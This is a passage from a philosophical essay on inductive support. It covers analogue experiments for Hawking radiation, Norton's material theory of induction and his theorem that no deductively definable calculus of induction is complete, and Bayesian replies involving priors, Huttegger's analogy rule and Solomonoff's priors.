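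Universality arguments are meant to supply this connection. In *On the Universality of Hawking Radiation*, Dardashti and colleagues draw on Gryb, Palacios and Thébault (2018) to distinguish two ways in which an effect can be insensitive to small-scale physics. An effect is robust if it would survive changes to the small-scale physics of one kind of system, and universal if it appears in systems made of quite different materials. Unruh and Schützhold's calculation can support both, because it describes how waves behave at short wavelengths without specifying whether molecules or the structure of space are responsible. The calculation therefore gives a reason, independent of the experiments, to connect the two halves of X.

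But the connection depends on whether its conditions hold. Crowther and colleagues point out that a privileged frame of reference at very short wavelengths would violate a symmetry of relativity, and that such violations are unlikely given the experiments that have looked for them. They accept that a different universality argument might avoid this problem. Experiments in more media cannot solve it, because they can show only that the effect is universal among systems we can build.

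*On the Limits of Experimental Knowledge* (2019) replies more broadly that scientists can learn from experiments about things they can neither reach nor manipulate, provided that an independent line of reasoning supports the step from source to target. The paper calls this inductive triangulation. Dardashti and colleagues give the Earth's core as an example of an unreachable target. To learn how well the iron there conducts heat, researchers squeezed iron samples between diamonds and heated them with lasers until the pressure and temperature matched those of a planet's core. Few people would deny that the experiment taught us something about the Earth's core.

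The inference about the core is easier, however, because the sample and the core are both iron, so what we know about iron supports it. As *What can bouncing oil droplets tell us about quantum mechanics?* (2019) points out, an analogue simulation uses a different material from the target by design, so it can usually inform us only about features that don't depend on the material. Only the universality argument supports the inference about a black hole.

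So the charge of circularity is too strong if it means that the network's conclusion is already among its premises. The physicist in the example began undecided about M, and the experiment gave her a reason to raise its probability. But the dependence of M on X is a premise that the experiments cannot establish. Someone who gives M the same probability whether or not X is true can consistently accept every laboratory result without learning anything about black holes.

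### Analogy as a reason to take a hypothesis seriously

Bartha claims less for analogies. According to Dardashti and colleagues, he follows Salmon in holding that a good analogy can give a hypothesis a non-negligible prior probability but cannot confirm it, because the facts behind the analogy are already known. Bartha's own theory requires an analogical argument to state clearly what connects the relevant features in the source. There must also be no known difference between source and target that would break that connection.

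Unruh's waterfall analogy meets these standards fairly well. In the fluid, the horizon and the behaviour of small waves near it explain the radiation. Unknown physics at very short wavelengths might break this connection in a black hole, but nobody knows that it does. The analogy therefore gives physicists a reason to take Hawking's prediction seriously, even if no one ever builds a dumb hole.

Dardashti and colleagues reply that Bartha's reason for denying confirmation doesn't apply to experiments. Unruh's comparison has been background knowledge since 1981, but Steinhauer's measurement was new evidence in 2016. The reply seems right, and it is compatible with both accounts. An analogy can help set the prior probability of M, and an experiment can then change that probability if we accept the arrow from X to M.

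Nappo and Cangiotti (2022), in *What is so special about analogue simulations?*, think that analogue simulation doesn't need a separate account. They treat dumb hole experiments as ordinary arguments from material analogy, Hesse's term for an analogy between systems that share properties as well as equations. They think such arguments can confirm hypotheses in a way that Bayesians should accept. They also reject Dardashti and colleagues' advice about which experiments to run. Dardashti and colleagues say that a fluid and a black hole share no physical properties and that only the models match, but Nappo and Cangiotti disagree.

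A non-negligible prior can matter a good deal once direct evidence arrives. Physicists have been using the Fermi space telescope to look for radiation from small black holes formed in the early universe, which would be hotter than large ones. Suppose it recorded a signal twenty times as probable if Hawking was right as if he was wrong. A physicist who began with a probability of 0.0001 for Hawking's prediction would still give it only 0.002, while one who began with 0.1 would give it 0.69. If Unruh's analogy is good, Bartha's account supports the second physicist over the first. But priors of 0.05 and 0.2 are both non-negligible, and the same signal would raise them to 0.51 and 0.83. Judging the hypothesis plausible is not enough to choose between those two figures.

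## Norton's proof that no calculus of induction is complete, 2003 to 2021

Norton argues that no calculus of inductive support can determine, without input from outside the calculus, whether a physicist should give Hawking's prediction a prior of 0.05 or 0.2. His case began in 2003 with the material theory of induction, and he later added a theorem that every such calculus is incomplete.

### Facts in place of rules

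After measuring a few samples of bismuth that melt at 271 degrees Celsius, chemists trust the conclusion that all samples of bismuth do. Nobody should draw the same kind of conclusion about wax from a few samples that melt at 91 degrees, although the argument has the same form. Norton (2003), in *A Material Theory of Induction*, explains the difference by a fact of chemistry. Bismuth is an element, and samples of an element generally share their physical properties, whereas "wax" is a name for many different mixtures of hydrocarbons. A rule that lets us infer from some samples to all of them would have to be restricted to things that are uniform in the right way, and we need facts about bismuth and wax to say which things those are.

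According to Norton's material theory of induction, every good inductive inference depends on facts like these, which hold only within some domain. Norton's slogan for this is "All induction is local". The facts warrant the inference even if the person making it doesn't know them, and they determine how strong it is. Some elements, such as sulphur, come in several forms with different melting points, so a conclusion about the melting point of all samples of an element is probable rather than certain. On this theory, someone who wants a safer inference should look for more facts.

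His 2021 chapter *Analogy* applies the theory to arguments by analogy. A fact of analogy warrants such an argument. This is a true claim about the source and the target that licenses carrying a feature from one to the other. For the used cars, the facts about their gearboxes could serve as the fact of analogy. If the gearboxes turned out to come from different production runs, the neighbour's car would no longer support the conclusion in this way, even if the two cars matched in every visible respect.

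Norton counts Bayes's theorem as one of the general rules, a template into which people insert their degrees of belief. For example, how strongly seeing a white swan supports the claim that all swans are white depends on how probable a white swan would be if the claim were false. That probability, like the car buyer's 0.7 and 0.3, has to come from outside the theorem.

A Bayesian can accept all this and reply that our beliefs about swans come from earlier evidence. A larger calculation could include that evidence, and a still larger one could include whatever we assumed in the previous one. Norton's theorem concerns where this series of larger calculations could end.

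### Keynes's paradox and the value of ignorance

The largest calculation would have to begin before any evidence, in a state that favours nothing. The traditional way to describe such a state is the principle of indifference, by which we should believe several possibilities equally if we have no grounds for preferring any of them. Keynes named the principle and showed how it leads to a contradiction.

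Suppose we know only that a man comes from France or from the British Isles. The probability that he is French is 1/2 by the principle. But the British Isles consist of Great Britain and Ireland, so we can also say that he comes from France, Great Britain or Ireland, and the probability then falls to 1/3, although we have learnt nothing new about him. Mill's rule for analogies had the same fault, since the buyer could raise her probability by listing the car's properties differently.

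One reply is that the principle applies to only one of the two lists. Norton (2008), in *Ignorance and Indifference*, answers with a puzzle adapted from the mathematician Richard von Mises, in which there is no reason to prefer either description. A glass contains wine and water, and we know only that the ratio of water to wine lies between 1/2 and 2, so the ratio of wine to water also lies between 1/2 and 2. If we spread our probability evenly over the ratio of water to wine, there is a 2/3 chance that the glass contains more water than wine, but if we spread it evenly over the ratio of wine to water, there is a 2/3 chance that it contains more wine than water.

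Some probability distributions do have the same form for both ratios. If the probability density is proportional to 1/x, where x is either ratio, the chance of more water than wine is 1/2. But Norton points out that arbitrarily many other distributions also have this symmetry, and that some problems have several symmetries that require different distributions.

He concludes that we should keep the principle and give up the assumption that a probability can represent ignorance. In complete ignorance, we give the same value, which he writes as I, to every claim that might be true or false. France, Great Britain, Ireland and the British Isles as a whole all get I, so splitting a possibility changes nothing. This value can't be a probability, because the probabilities for Great Britain and Ireland would have to add up to the probability for the British Isles. Then I + I = I, so I would be zero,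 but the probabilities of all the possibilities must add up to 1. A probability of zero would also stay at zero whatever we learnt about the man.

Other philosophers represent ignorance by a set of probability functions, some of which make the man almost certainly French and others almost certainly not. In *Why Not Bayes*, a chapter of the 2021 book, Norton replies that such sets are inadequate if they cannot reproduce his neutral state and unnecessary if they can. He dismisses them too quickly, because a set of functions can also represent states between complete ignorance and a precise opinion, and a single method for all of these states may be useful.

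A state of ignorance is of little use unless evidence can move us out of it. According to *No Place to Stand*, Norton long hoped to find a calculus that starts from a truly neutral state and then incorporates evidence. His attempts kept failing, and he came to think they failed for a reason of principle.

### What a complete calculus would have to do

Norton needed a precise account of what a complete calculus of induction would achieve. *The Ideal of the Completeness of Calculi of Inductive Inference* (Norton 2015) introduces this account with a Bayesian argument for preferring simple hypotheses. Suppose ten simple hypotheses and a hundred complicated ones fit the data equally well. If we give half of the prior probability to each group and divide it evenly within the group, each simple hypothesis gets 0.05 and each complicated one 0.005. Each simple hypothesis is then ten times as probable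 as each complicated one, and the data don't change that ratio. But we could also have given all 110 hypotheses the same prior, and then the simple ones would have no advantage.

The probability calculus permits both assignments. Our choice between them is external inductive content, meaning a judgement of support that the calculation uses but does not derive. Norton does not say the choice is unjustified. We may have good evidence that simple hypotheses tend to succeed in some field, but that evidence lies outside the calculation.

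A calculus would be inductively complete for a domain if the propositions in that domain alone determined every strength of support within it. The domain can be as large as we like, and could even be the finite set of all hypotheses and evidence that scientists have ever considered. If a calculus were complete for that domain, we could compute the answer to any question about what the evidence supports, just as we can compute that the thousandth prime number is 7,919.

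Such a calculus could use only what is present among the propositions. Norton takes this to mean their deductive relations, that is, which propositions entail, contradict or are compatible with which others. He calls a calculus that uses only these relations "deductively definable".

His example in *No Place to Stand* is an art thief who is hiding in Boston, New York, Philadelphia or Pittsburgh. These four possibilities are the atoms, the most specific claims in the problem. All other claims combine them, as when the police learn that the thief is in an Atlantic port and so in Boston, New York or Philadelphia. One deductively definable calculus simply counts atoms. If #A is the number of atoms in a claim A, and [A | B] is the strength with which B supports A, then

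$$[A \mid B] = \frac{\#(A \,\&\, B)}{\#B}$$

The evidence that the thief is in a port therefore supports Boston to degree 1/3. We can reach the same result indirectly from the usual axioms of probability if we add that all atoms are equally probable. The axioms alone do not determine the probabilities.

A deductively definable calculus need not be probabilistic. The evidence also gives "Boston or Pittsburgh" a probability of 1/3, which Norton finds odd because Pittsburgh is not a port and the evidence rules it out. His alternative, the specific conditioning logic, multiplies the fraction above by #(A & B)/#A. Boston keeps its 1/3, but "Boston or Pittsburgh" drops to 1/6 because only one of the two cities fits the evidence. His theorem covers this calculus and many others.

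But deductive definability excludes most of the probability assignments that people use. Suppose the police give the four cities probabilities of 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4. All four cities have the same deductive relations to the other claims, so the police can't use those relations to decide which city should get 0.4. They must have some other reason, such as the thief's past habits.

### Why only the number of atoms matters

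The symmetry theorem makes this last point general. If we exchange the labels "Boston" and "New York" everywhere, every entailment in the problem remains an entailment. A calculus that uses only entailments must then give Boston and New York the same support from the same evidence. More generally, two strengths must be equal whenever we can turn one pair of claims into the other by relabelling atoms, and we can do this exactly when the numbers of atoms match. For a calculus in which the support for A from B depends only on how A and B are related to each other and to the atoms, there is therefore some function f such that

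$$[A \mid B] = f\big(\#(A\,\&\,B),\ \#(A\,\&\,\text{not-}B),\ \#(\text{not-}A\,\&\,B),\ \#(\text{not-}A\,\&\,\text{not-}B)\big)$$

For Boston and the port evidence, the four numbers are 1, 0, 2 and 1, the same as for New York. Norton proves a general version for m propositions, in which f depends on 2ᵐ numbers, one for each way the propositions could be true or false together. The function f differs between calculi, but it always depends only on these counts.

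### Splitting possibilities

With only four atoms, the police can't represent that New York has more hiding places than Boston. They can add this information by disjunctive refinement, which splits an atom into finer possibilities that together are equivalent to it. If they split Boston into ten hiding places and New York into thirty, the atom-counting calculus gives New York three times as much support as Boston.

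Splitting can reveal important information. In *What Logics of Induction are There?*, Norton considers someone who has seen the sun rise every day from Monday to Thursday and expects it to rise on Friday. If she splits "the sun rose" by how long it stayed up, she might find that it stayed up for 40 minutes on Monday, 30 on Tuesday, 20 on Wednesday and 10 on Thursday. In that case, she is probably in the Arctic at the beginning of winter and should not expect a sunrise on Friday.

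At some point, however, further splitting should stop making a difference. In a two-party election, it may be relevant that one party has a hundred candidates and the other only two. But a forecast shouldn't change if we split "candidate 23 wins" into "candidate 23 wins and one bat nests in the belfry", "candidate 23 wins and two bats nest in the belfry", and so on. Norton calls this requirement asymptotic stability. As we split possibilities ever more finely, each strength of support must approach a limit that doesn't depend on how we split them.

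Norton illustrates how this should work with a dart landing at random on a square board. The largest circle that fits in the square covers π/4 of it, or about 78.5 per cent. If we divide the board into ten equally probable parts and assign eight to the circle, the probability of landing inside is 0.8. With a hundred parts, 79 of them assigned to the circle, it is 0.79, and finer divisions bring it as close to π/4 as we like. This works because we know that the parts should have equal areas, and that fact is not a deductive relation between propositions.

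Now take two atoms, a₁ and a₂, and suppose we know that one of them is true. By the symmetry theorem, they have equal support. Then somebody splits a₁ into 99 parts and leaves a₂ whole. There are now a hundred atoms, and 99 of them belong to a₁. If she had split a₂ instead, 99 of the hundred would belong to a₂. The atom-counting calculus gives these results:

| How we split the possibilities | Support for a₁ | Support for a₂ |
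|---|---|---|
| Neither is split | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| a₁ into 99 parts | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| a₂ into 99 parts | 0.01 | 0.99 |
| Both into 99 parts | 0.50 | 0.50 |

Norton calls such splitting malicious. In the art thief example, a corrupt police officer could direct a search towards Boston by dividing the city into a thousand hiding places while leaving New York and Philadelphia with ten each. That would raise Boston's support from 1/3 to 0.98. Another officer could do the same for New York, and however far the splitting had gone, either officer could reverse the result by splitting further. If the calculus used only deductive relations, nothing in it would distinguish a list of real hiding places from a list of bats.

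### The no-go theorem

Norton (2010), in *Deductively Definable Logics of Induction*, turned this difficulty into a proof. His example there had two rival claims of two atoms each, either of which could grow to 97 atoms out of a hundred. He extended the result in 2019 to calculi that define strengths indirectly, through axioms, and corrected a mistake, since the earlier version had overlooked the need for the last of three conditions:

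- The calculus is deductively definable.
- It is asymptotically stable.
- It is continuous, which means that when all the other counts of atoms are very large, a fixed change in one count makes almost no difference.

If a calculus meets all three conditions, every strength of support converges to the same value. Norton calls such a calculus trivial, because under it all the evidence in science would support every scientific hypothesis equally.

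The art thief example illustrates the proof. Take again a calculus in which the support for A from B depends only on A, B and the atoms. We would expect the port evidence to support "Boston or New York" more than Boston alone, and counting the original atoms gives them 2/3 and 1/3. But suppose we split Boston and Pittsburgh into two atoms each. Four atoms now fit the evidence, two of them in Boston, and the two in Pittsburgh do not fit it. If we split Philadelphia and Pittsburgh instead, four atoms again fit the evidence, two of them in "Boston or New York", and the two in Pittsburgh again do not. The counts are identical, so the calculus must give Boston in the first case the same support as "Boston or New York" in the second.

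From here we can keep splitting in both cases so that the counts always match. Both strengths must converge, and by asymptotic stability their limits don't depend on how we split. So the limits are equal, and in the limit the evidence supports Boston as strongly as "Boston or New York". The same argument applies to any two strengths that involve the same pattern of entailment, contradiction and compatibility.

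Norton uses continuity to connect the different patterns. If the evidence entails a claim, no atom makes the evidence true and the claim false. Adding one such atom among billions would break the entailment, but by continuity it would hardly change the strength of support. The limits for the two patterns must therefore agree as well. By changing one count at a time, Norton extends this agreement to every pattern, including the support that a claim gives to itself and the support it gives to its own negation. These are the top and bottom of the scale, so every strength of support between them must have the same limit too.

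Without continuity, there can be a different limit for each pattern. For example, in a calculus with three values, evidence could support a claim fully if it entails the claim, not at all if it contradicts the claim, and to an intermediate degree I in every other case. This calculus uses only deductive relations, and splitting atoms never changes its values. It is not strictly trivial, but it adds nothing to what deduction already establishes. It is also very close to Norton's 2008 state of ignorance, in which every claim that might be true or false has the same value. Such a calculus can therefore represent complete ignorance, but only evidence that proves or refutes a claim can change the claim's value from I.

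The philosopher Hilary Putnam had earlier found another limit on formal theories of induction. He showed that for any computable method of prediction, we can construct a regular series that the method never learns to predict. Norton notes that this work grew into formal learning theory. Putnam's result concerns what a method can eventually learn from unlimited evidence, whereas Norton's concerns whether a calculus can determine how strongly the evidence we have at one time supports a claim.

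Michael Titelbaum's result is closer to Norton's. It builds on a puzzle by Nelson Goodman, who called a thing "grue" if it is green and examined before some future date, or blue and not examined before then. Every green emerald we have examined is also grue, so it seems to support "all emeralds are grue" as well as "all emeralds are green". According to Norton, Titelbaum used the symmetry between such properties to argue that the form of our sentences can never make evidence favour one hypothesis over another. Norton's proof also starts from a symmetry, but it works even for propositions with no internal structure, and it reaches its conclusion by splitting possibilities.

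### What the theorem leaves standing

Norton compares his theorem to Kurt Gödel's proof that no finite set of axioms yields all the truths of arithmetic, although in his 2015 guide he calls his own result "rather banal" by comparison. Scientists can still use probabilities, just as mathematicians kept using axioms after Gödel, but if Norton is right, they can't treat a calculus as the whole of inductive reasoning.

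In *Why Not Bayes*, Norton calls Bayesian analysis "a wonderful instrument" in domains whose facts warrant it. For example, a physical theory may supply the chances of various outcomes, and the set-up of an experiment may supply the priors. He also credits Bayesians with a way to combine evidence that points in opposite directions. Fossils once suggested that the Earth was very old, while its temperature and Newton's law of cooling suggested that it was young. We can't weigh this evidence just by following the advice to accept the best explanation, but we can calculate the answer if we can state the relevant probabilities.

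The same chapter gives examples of what happens when nothing warrants the probabilities. In one, Peter van Inwagen asked why there is anything at all. He argued that only one possible world has nothing in it, while infinitely many have something, so if we spread our probability roughly evenly over all the worlds, the probability that there would be nothing is zero. Norton objects that the premise contains too little to support such a strong conclusion. Van Inwagen is in effect counting atoms, and we could reverse his conclusion by giving half of the probability to the empty world.

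Norton raises a similar objection to the doomsday argument, which uses only the fact that the world has lasted t years so far. The argument assumes that if the world will last T years in all, we are equally likely to find ourselves in any of them, so the probability of finding ourselves in year t is 1/T. With equal priors, the world is then ten times as likely to end now as to last ten times as long as it has. Norton attributes this conclusion to the use of a probability model that no facts support.

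Norton argues that we cannot eliminate external content by calculating the support for it. If we merge that calculation with the original one, the theorem applies to the merged calculation. If we keep them separate, we need a principle for carrying results from one into the other, and the calculus does not contain that principle.

### Preferred languages and Solomonoff's priors

If splitting causes the trouble, we could forbid it. For a die, we could take the six faces as the proper atoms and not let anyone split them further. Norton developed this idea himself in his 2010 paper and traced it to the equally likely cases of Pascal and Fermat in the seventeenth century. For a fair die, we may treat the six faces as equally likely, or "odd" and "even", but not "one", "two" and "three or more".

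Once we have chosen such preferred divisions, non-trivial calculi become possible, and some general results follow. For example, a hypothesis with more than minimal initial support might entail an endless series of predictions. In a large family of these calculi, if enough of those predictions come true, the next one becomes almost certain. But we need some reason to choose the six faces, such as the symmetry of the die or a record of past throws. That reason is about dice, so the calculus is no longer complete. We also can't avoid choosing by splitting everything as finely as possible. Norton points out that there is no finest division, because we can always split each possibility again by adding some irrelevant detail.

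Ray Solomonoff made a more ambitious proposal in 1964. He measured the complexity of a hypothesis by the length of the shortest computer program that generates it, and made its prior probability fall exponentially with that length. In the simplest version, each additional binary digit halves the prior, so a hypothesis that needs a 100-digit program starts out about a thousand times as probable as one that needs 110 digits. This method seems to give every hypothesis a prior without requiring any knowledge of the subject.

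Norton objects that Solomonoff's priors contain the assumption that we live in a world where we should favour hypotheses with short programs. A defender could answer that favouring them is a requirement of reason and makes no claim about the world. But the priors would still not be deductively definable, because two atoms can stand in the same deductive relations and have programs of very different lengths.

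The length of a program also depends on the programming language. Changing to a language that shortens one hypothesis by 20 digits relative to another multiplies the ratio of their priors by about a million. Such differences have a fixed limit for any two general-purpose languages, because we can write a program in one that translates from the other, so enough evidence will outweigh them. But when evidence is limited, the choice of language can determine the answer, and the theory has no rule for choosing one.

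Norton also rejects a third escape, letting people choose their own priors, because the resulting probabilities mix support with opinion.

### Is deductive definability a fair test?

The theorem matters only if a complete calculus has to be deductively definable. Norton moves from "using only the propositions of the domain" to "using only their deductive relations" because he thinks the propositions offer nothing else. But propositions also have meanings. For example, the claims that a coin has a 70 per cent chance of landing heads on its next toss and that it will land heads on that toss neither entail nor contradict each other. Yet most people who understand them would agree that if all we know is the chance, we should expect heads to degree 0.7.

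The philosopher David Lewis called the rule behind this judgement the principal principle. Norton treats a version of it as one of the principles that carry results from one calculation into another, and so places it outside the calculus. A Bayesian could reply that it belongs to inductive logic just as much as the axioms of probability do. The calculus would then use what propositions mean as well as what they entail, and the theorem would not apply to it directly. Such a calculus might still be incomplete. We can use the principal principle to work out what to expect if we know the coin's chance of landing heads, but not to work out how probable the different chances are before we toss the coin.

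The theorem gives Keynes no reason to change his mind either. He thought that support is a logical relation we can sometimes grasp directly, but he did not claim that deductive relations determine it. He also doubted that most inductive arguments have a numerical strength. The theorem does suggest that a person who relies on such insight can't replace it with a computation.

Carnap's systems are a harder test, because he did want a calculus. For two tosses of a coin, the atoms are heads-heads, heads-tails, tails-heads and tails-tails. Deductive definability would require each to have a probability of 1/4, so the outcome of one toss would tell us nothing about the other. The Johnson-Carnap rule with every a equal to 1 gives them probabilities of 1/3, 1/6, 1/6 and 1/3, which makes heads more probable after heads. Carnap could do this because in his language, heads-heads is described as the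 same outcome occurring twice, whereas the simple logic in Norton's proof treats each atom as an unanalysed whole. This structure is part of the sentences, so it seems unfair to call it external.

Norton expects a version of his theorem to hold for richer languages, because we can split properties as well as atoms. In the botanist's case, if the possible colours are red, orange and blue and every a is 1, the first flower has a 1/3 probability of being red. If she splits red into scarlet and crimson and gives each an a of 1, the probability becomes 2/4, and with 98 shades of red it would be 98/100. She can keep it at 1/3 by dividing red's single imaginary flower among the shades, but then she has chosen red, orange and blue as the proper starting list, and a colleague who started from the shades would disagree. The example makes Norton's expectation plausible, but he only sketches the extension.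 His proof covers only finite sets of propositions and their simplest logical combinations.

The theorem also creates a difficulty for the material theory. Suppose we add the fact that samples of an element generally share their melting points. A deductively definable calculus would treat this as one more proposition with its own entailments, so adding it would not strengthen the inference about bismuth. Norton acknowledged this in a footnote in 2010. A fact can warrant an inference only if we also bring in an inductive notion from outside, for instance by reading "generally" as a statement of how far one sample supports a conclusion about the rest.

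Even if the theorem holds as widely as Norton thinks, it shows only that something outside the calculus must contribute to every useful judgement of support. That could be a fact about bismuth, but it could also be a principle of reason, as Solomonoff's defenders might say, or a personal judgement of the kind de Finetti allowed. To show that it must be a fact like the one about bismuth, Norton has to rely on cases such as bismuth and wax.

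## What the argument does to models of analogy, and the Bayesian replies, 2019 to 2026

Even if no calculus of induction is complete, a doctor can keep using Huttegger's rule and a physicist can keep using the Bayesian network for Hawking radiation, but both have to say where their inputs come from. Norton's 2019 paper does not discuss these models, so the application of his argument to them here is not his. A limited search found no reply to the 2019 theorem published up to October 2026. The Bayesian replies discussed below are positions that Bayesians already held, or objections to other parts of his theory.

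### The inputs that the models cannot derive

In the earlier example, a drug helped eighteen of twenty men, and no woman has yet taken it. With three outcomes (improves, stays the same, gets worse), every a equal to 1 and an analogy parameter b of 0.5, Huttegger's rule gives a probability of 10/13, or 0.77, that the first woman improves. The doctor has made at least five decisions to reach this figure.

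The doctor chose three outcomes, although she could have graded the patients more finely, and she sorted the patients by sex. Suppose four of the men were over seventy, including the two who did not improve, and the first woman is over seventy as well. If the doctor sorts by age instead and leaves the other numbers alone, the woman belongs with these four men, and her probability of improving is (2 + 0.5 × 16 + 1)/(4 + 0.5 × 16 + 3), or 0.73. The figure changes little, but the prediction, which rested entirely on an analogy when the patients were sorted by sex, now rests partly on four patients of the woman's own type.

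The doctor also judged that the order of the men's results makes no difference. Suppose the two failures were the last two men, treated after the pharmacist opened a new batch. A doctor who suspects that the batch had gone off should not use the rule, but she can't find this out from the totals of eighteen and twenty, so she has to know something about the batch.

Finally, she chose the a's and b. The table shows the first woman's probability when the doctor changes one decision and keeps the others.

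| Decision | Original choice | New choice | Probability that the first woman improves |
|---|---|---|---|
| None changed | | | 0.77 |
| Outcomes | three | ten, nine of them kinds of failure | 0.50 |
| Outcomes | three | ten, eight of them grades of improvement | 0.85 |
| Types | by sex | by age | 0.73 |
| Every a | 1 | 5 | 0.56 |
| b | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.56 |
| b | 0.5 | 1 | 0.83 |

The network for Hawking radiation needs a prior probability for X, the claim that physics at very short wavelengths does not significantly affect the radiation. A physicist might try to derive it from Unruh and Schützhold's three conditions under which X holds. If she gives each condition a probability of 0.8 and treats them as independent, X has a probability of at least 0.8³, or 0.51, which is above one half, as Dardashti and colleagues wanted. But instead of one number that she could not derive, she now has to justify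 three others and the judgement that the conditions are independent. The result is sensitive to those numbers, since a probability of 0.7 for each condition lowers the minimum for X to 0.34.

### Ten outcomes instead of three

The change from 0.77 to 0.50 is the clearest example of Norton's disjunctive refinement in a model of analogy. The doctor replaces "stays the same" and "gets worse" with nine kinds of failure, such as "slightly worse" and "worse with a rash". She has the same twenty patients and the same eighteen improvements. Each outcome starts with one imaginary patient, so the rule now gives

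$$\frac{0.5 \times 18 + 1}{0.5 \times 20 + 10} = \frac{10}{20} = 0.50$$

If she splits "improves" into eight grades instead, the probability that the woman improves to some degree is (9 + 8)/(10 + 10), or 0.85.

Like the botanist with her shades of red, the doctor can avoid both results by dividing the original imaginary patients among the finer outcomes. Huttegger's assumptions allow this, since they require only that the a's be positive, but they also allow an a of 1 for each of the ten. She might defend her choice by pointing out that about a third of patients improved on earlier drugs for the same illness. That would be a good reason, but it is itself an argument by analogy from the earlier drugs to this one.

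A larger trial on men would reduce the difference. If 1,800 of 2,000 men had improved, the rule would give 0.90 with three outcomes and 0.89 with ten, but still only 0.45 with a thousand. In practice nobody lists a thousand outcomes for a drug, and clinicians have good reasons not to, but those reasons come from medicine.

Huttegger's own theorem leaves b and the a's open, because it establishes only that such constants exist. Norton adds a reason to doubt that a further formal axiom could fix them. Suppose we required b to equal the share of recorded properties that men and women have in common. If they share five of ten, b is 0.5. If we replace one shared property with six finer ones that they also share, they have ten in common out of fifteen, so b rises to 0.67 and the woman's probability of improving rises to 0.80. If we instead split one of the differences in the same way, b falls to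 0.33 and the probability to 0.72. The result depends on how finely we divide the properties, which is also the fault in Mill's rule for counting them. The example doesn't show that every possible axiom would fail, and Norton proved his theorem only for a simpler language than the one Huttegger's rule uses. But anyone who proposes an axiom for b should check whether b changes when we describe the patients in more detail.

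### What b and X have in common with a fact of analogy

X is close to a fact of analogy in Norton's sense. It is a factual claim about both laboratory fluids and black holes, and if it is true, it gives us a reason to extend what we learn from one to the other.

The two approaches differ when nobody knows whether X is true. Norton (2020), in *Author's Responses*, a set of replies to articles about his book, says that a warranting fact has to be true and that an inference without one is a fallacy. Scientists who don't know the fact may suppose it provisionally, but they then take on an "evidential debt", which means later work has to show that the fact is true. The network instead gives X a probability and calculates with it. With the numbers used earlier, a physicist who gives X a probability of 0.5 ends with a probability of 0.62 for the black hole model after one positive experiment. A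 follower of Norton would say that the experiment supports the model as strongly as the physics allows if X is true, and not at all if X is false. The figure of 0.62 matches neither case because it averages over her uncertainty about whether X is true.

This averaging is useful to a physicist who has to decide whether to pay for another experiment before anyone settles X. She can also use the network to see how much the result depends on X. With priors for X between 0.01 and 0.9, the same experiment leaves the probability of the black hole model anywhere between 0.21 and 0.77. But if asked how strongly the experiment supports the model, she can't answer "0.62" without adding "given my opinion of X".

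The parameter b is less like a fact of analogy, because it is a number and can't be true or false by itself. In the example of the two towns with the same restaurants, 0.5 would be the right value if each visit in one town attracted half as many further diners in the other town as it did at home. In that case b would describe a real process, which somebody could measure by counting diners. The drug trial has no such process that would make 0.5 the right value. If men and women break down the drug with the same enzyme, that supports the inference from men to women and might well serve as a fact of analogy, but it doesn't follow that one man's result should count half as much as one woman's. A doctor who learnt about the enzyme would probably raise her b, but the rule doesn't specify by how much.

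### Consistency without completeness

A Bayesian in de Finetti's tradition can accept all this, because on this view the inputs are supposed to come from the person who makes the prediction. Huttegger describes the result as a "relative rationality", in which our predictions must fit the assumptions we have made, but no starting judgements are required of everyone. A doctor who accepts the assumptions behind the rule, and her own values for the a's and b, must predict 0.77, and she would be inconsistent if she predicted 0.60. Deductive logic doesn't supply the premises of an argument either, and nobody calls it a failure for that reason. If probability is a logic of consistency, it doesn't need the completeness that Norton's theorem rules out.

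This seems to be the best defence of models like Huttegger's, and it explains why he put so much work into the assumptions. When two doctors disagree, they can find out whether the cause is the order of results, the sorting of patients, or b. With the rules of the 1980s, they could only have compared answers.

The defence also has a drawback, because consistency alone does not determine b. Suppose the company that makes the drug sets b at 1 and reports a probability of 0.83 for the first woman, while a regulator sets b at 0.1 and gets 0.56. Both are consistent. Most of us would look at earlier drugs to find out who has the better estimate of how much men's results should count for women. A Bayesian can include that evidence by treating b as unknown, giving its possible values prior probabilities and updating on the earlier trials. The company and the regulator may then disagree about those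 priors, and about which earlier drugs are similar enough to include.

De Finetti claimed that probability theory does more than keep beliefs consistent. In a passage Norton quotes, he says that it has "autonomous validity" and that induction is the derived notion. If that were right, there would be no further question about which of two people with consistent beliefs had judged the evidence better. *Why Not Bayes* objects that this is backwards, because we want to know how strongly the fossil record supports the theory of evolution, and the answer should not depend on what anybody believes.

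The same chapter, *Why Not Bayes*, also questions whether consistency requires probabilities at all. Any deductive proof that it does must start from premises at least as strong as its conclusion, so the chapter argues that we might as well assume the conclusion at the outset. This objection is too broad, since it would apply to every proof in mathematics. Proofs are useful when we find their premises easier to accept than their conclusions. A fairer approach is to examine the premises one by one, as the chapter also does for the Dutch book argument.

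One premise is that a person has a single price for each ticket at which she would either buy or sell. The car buyer might instead pay at most 50 pence for a ticket that pays £1 if the car lasts, and sell one for no less than 80 pence. For a ticket that pays £1 if the car fails, she might pay at most 20 pence and ask for at least 50. A bookmaker still can't make a certain profit from her, because the two tickets together always pay £1, and she would pay at most 70 pence for the pair and sell it for no less than £1.30. Her prices don't amount to any single probability. She can therefore be consistent without having an exact number, which may be the more honest position when her only evidence is her neighbour's car.

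### Whether evidence can replace the prior

Many Bayesians answer worries about priors by pointing out that evidence eventually outweighs the prior. Leonard Savage, one of the founders of subjective Bayesianism, proved that, under suitable conditions, people who start with different priors will almost certainly come to agree on the true hypothesis as they collect more evidence.

Norton replies with what he calls an indelibility theorem. Dividing Bayes's theorem for one hypothesis by Bayes's theorem for its rival gives

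$$\frac{P(H_1 \mid E)}{P(H_2 \mid E)} = \frac{P(E \mid H_1)}{P(E \mid H_2)} \times \frac{P(H_1)}{P(H_2)}$$

The odds after the evidence, on the left, equal the ratio of the likelihoods times the prior odds. Suppose the evidence is a thousand times as probable if H₁ is true as if H₂ is. Someone who began with even odds now favours H₁ by a thousand to one, while someone who began at 100,000 to 1 against H₁ is still at 100 to 1 against it. For any fixed body of evidence and any final odds, some choice of prior odds will produce those final odds.

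The two results are compatible because Savage fixed the priors and let the evidence grow, whereas Norton fixes the evidence and lets the priors vary. If the person who started at 1 to 100,000 gets a second, independent body of evidence of the same strength, her odds on H₁ rise to 10 to 1. A colleague who started at 1 to 10 billion and saw all the same evidence would still have odds of only 1 to 10,000 on H₁. Scientists always have some definite amount of evidence, so we can't say that the posterior probability reflects only the evidence unless we also say which priors were acceptable.

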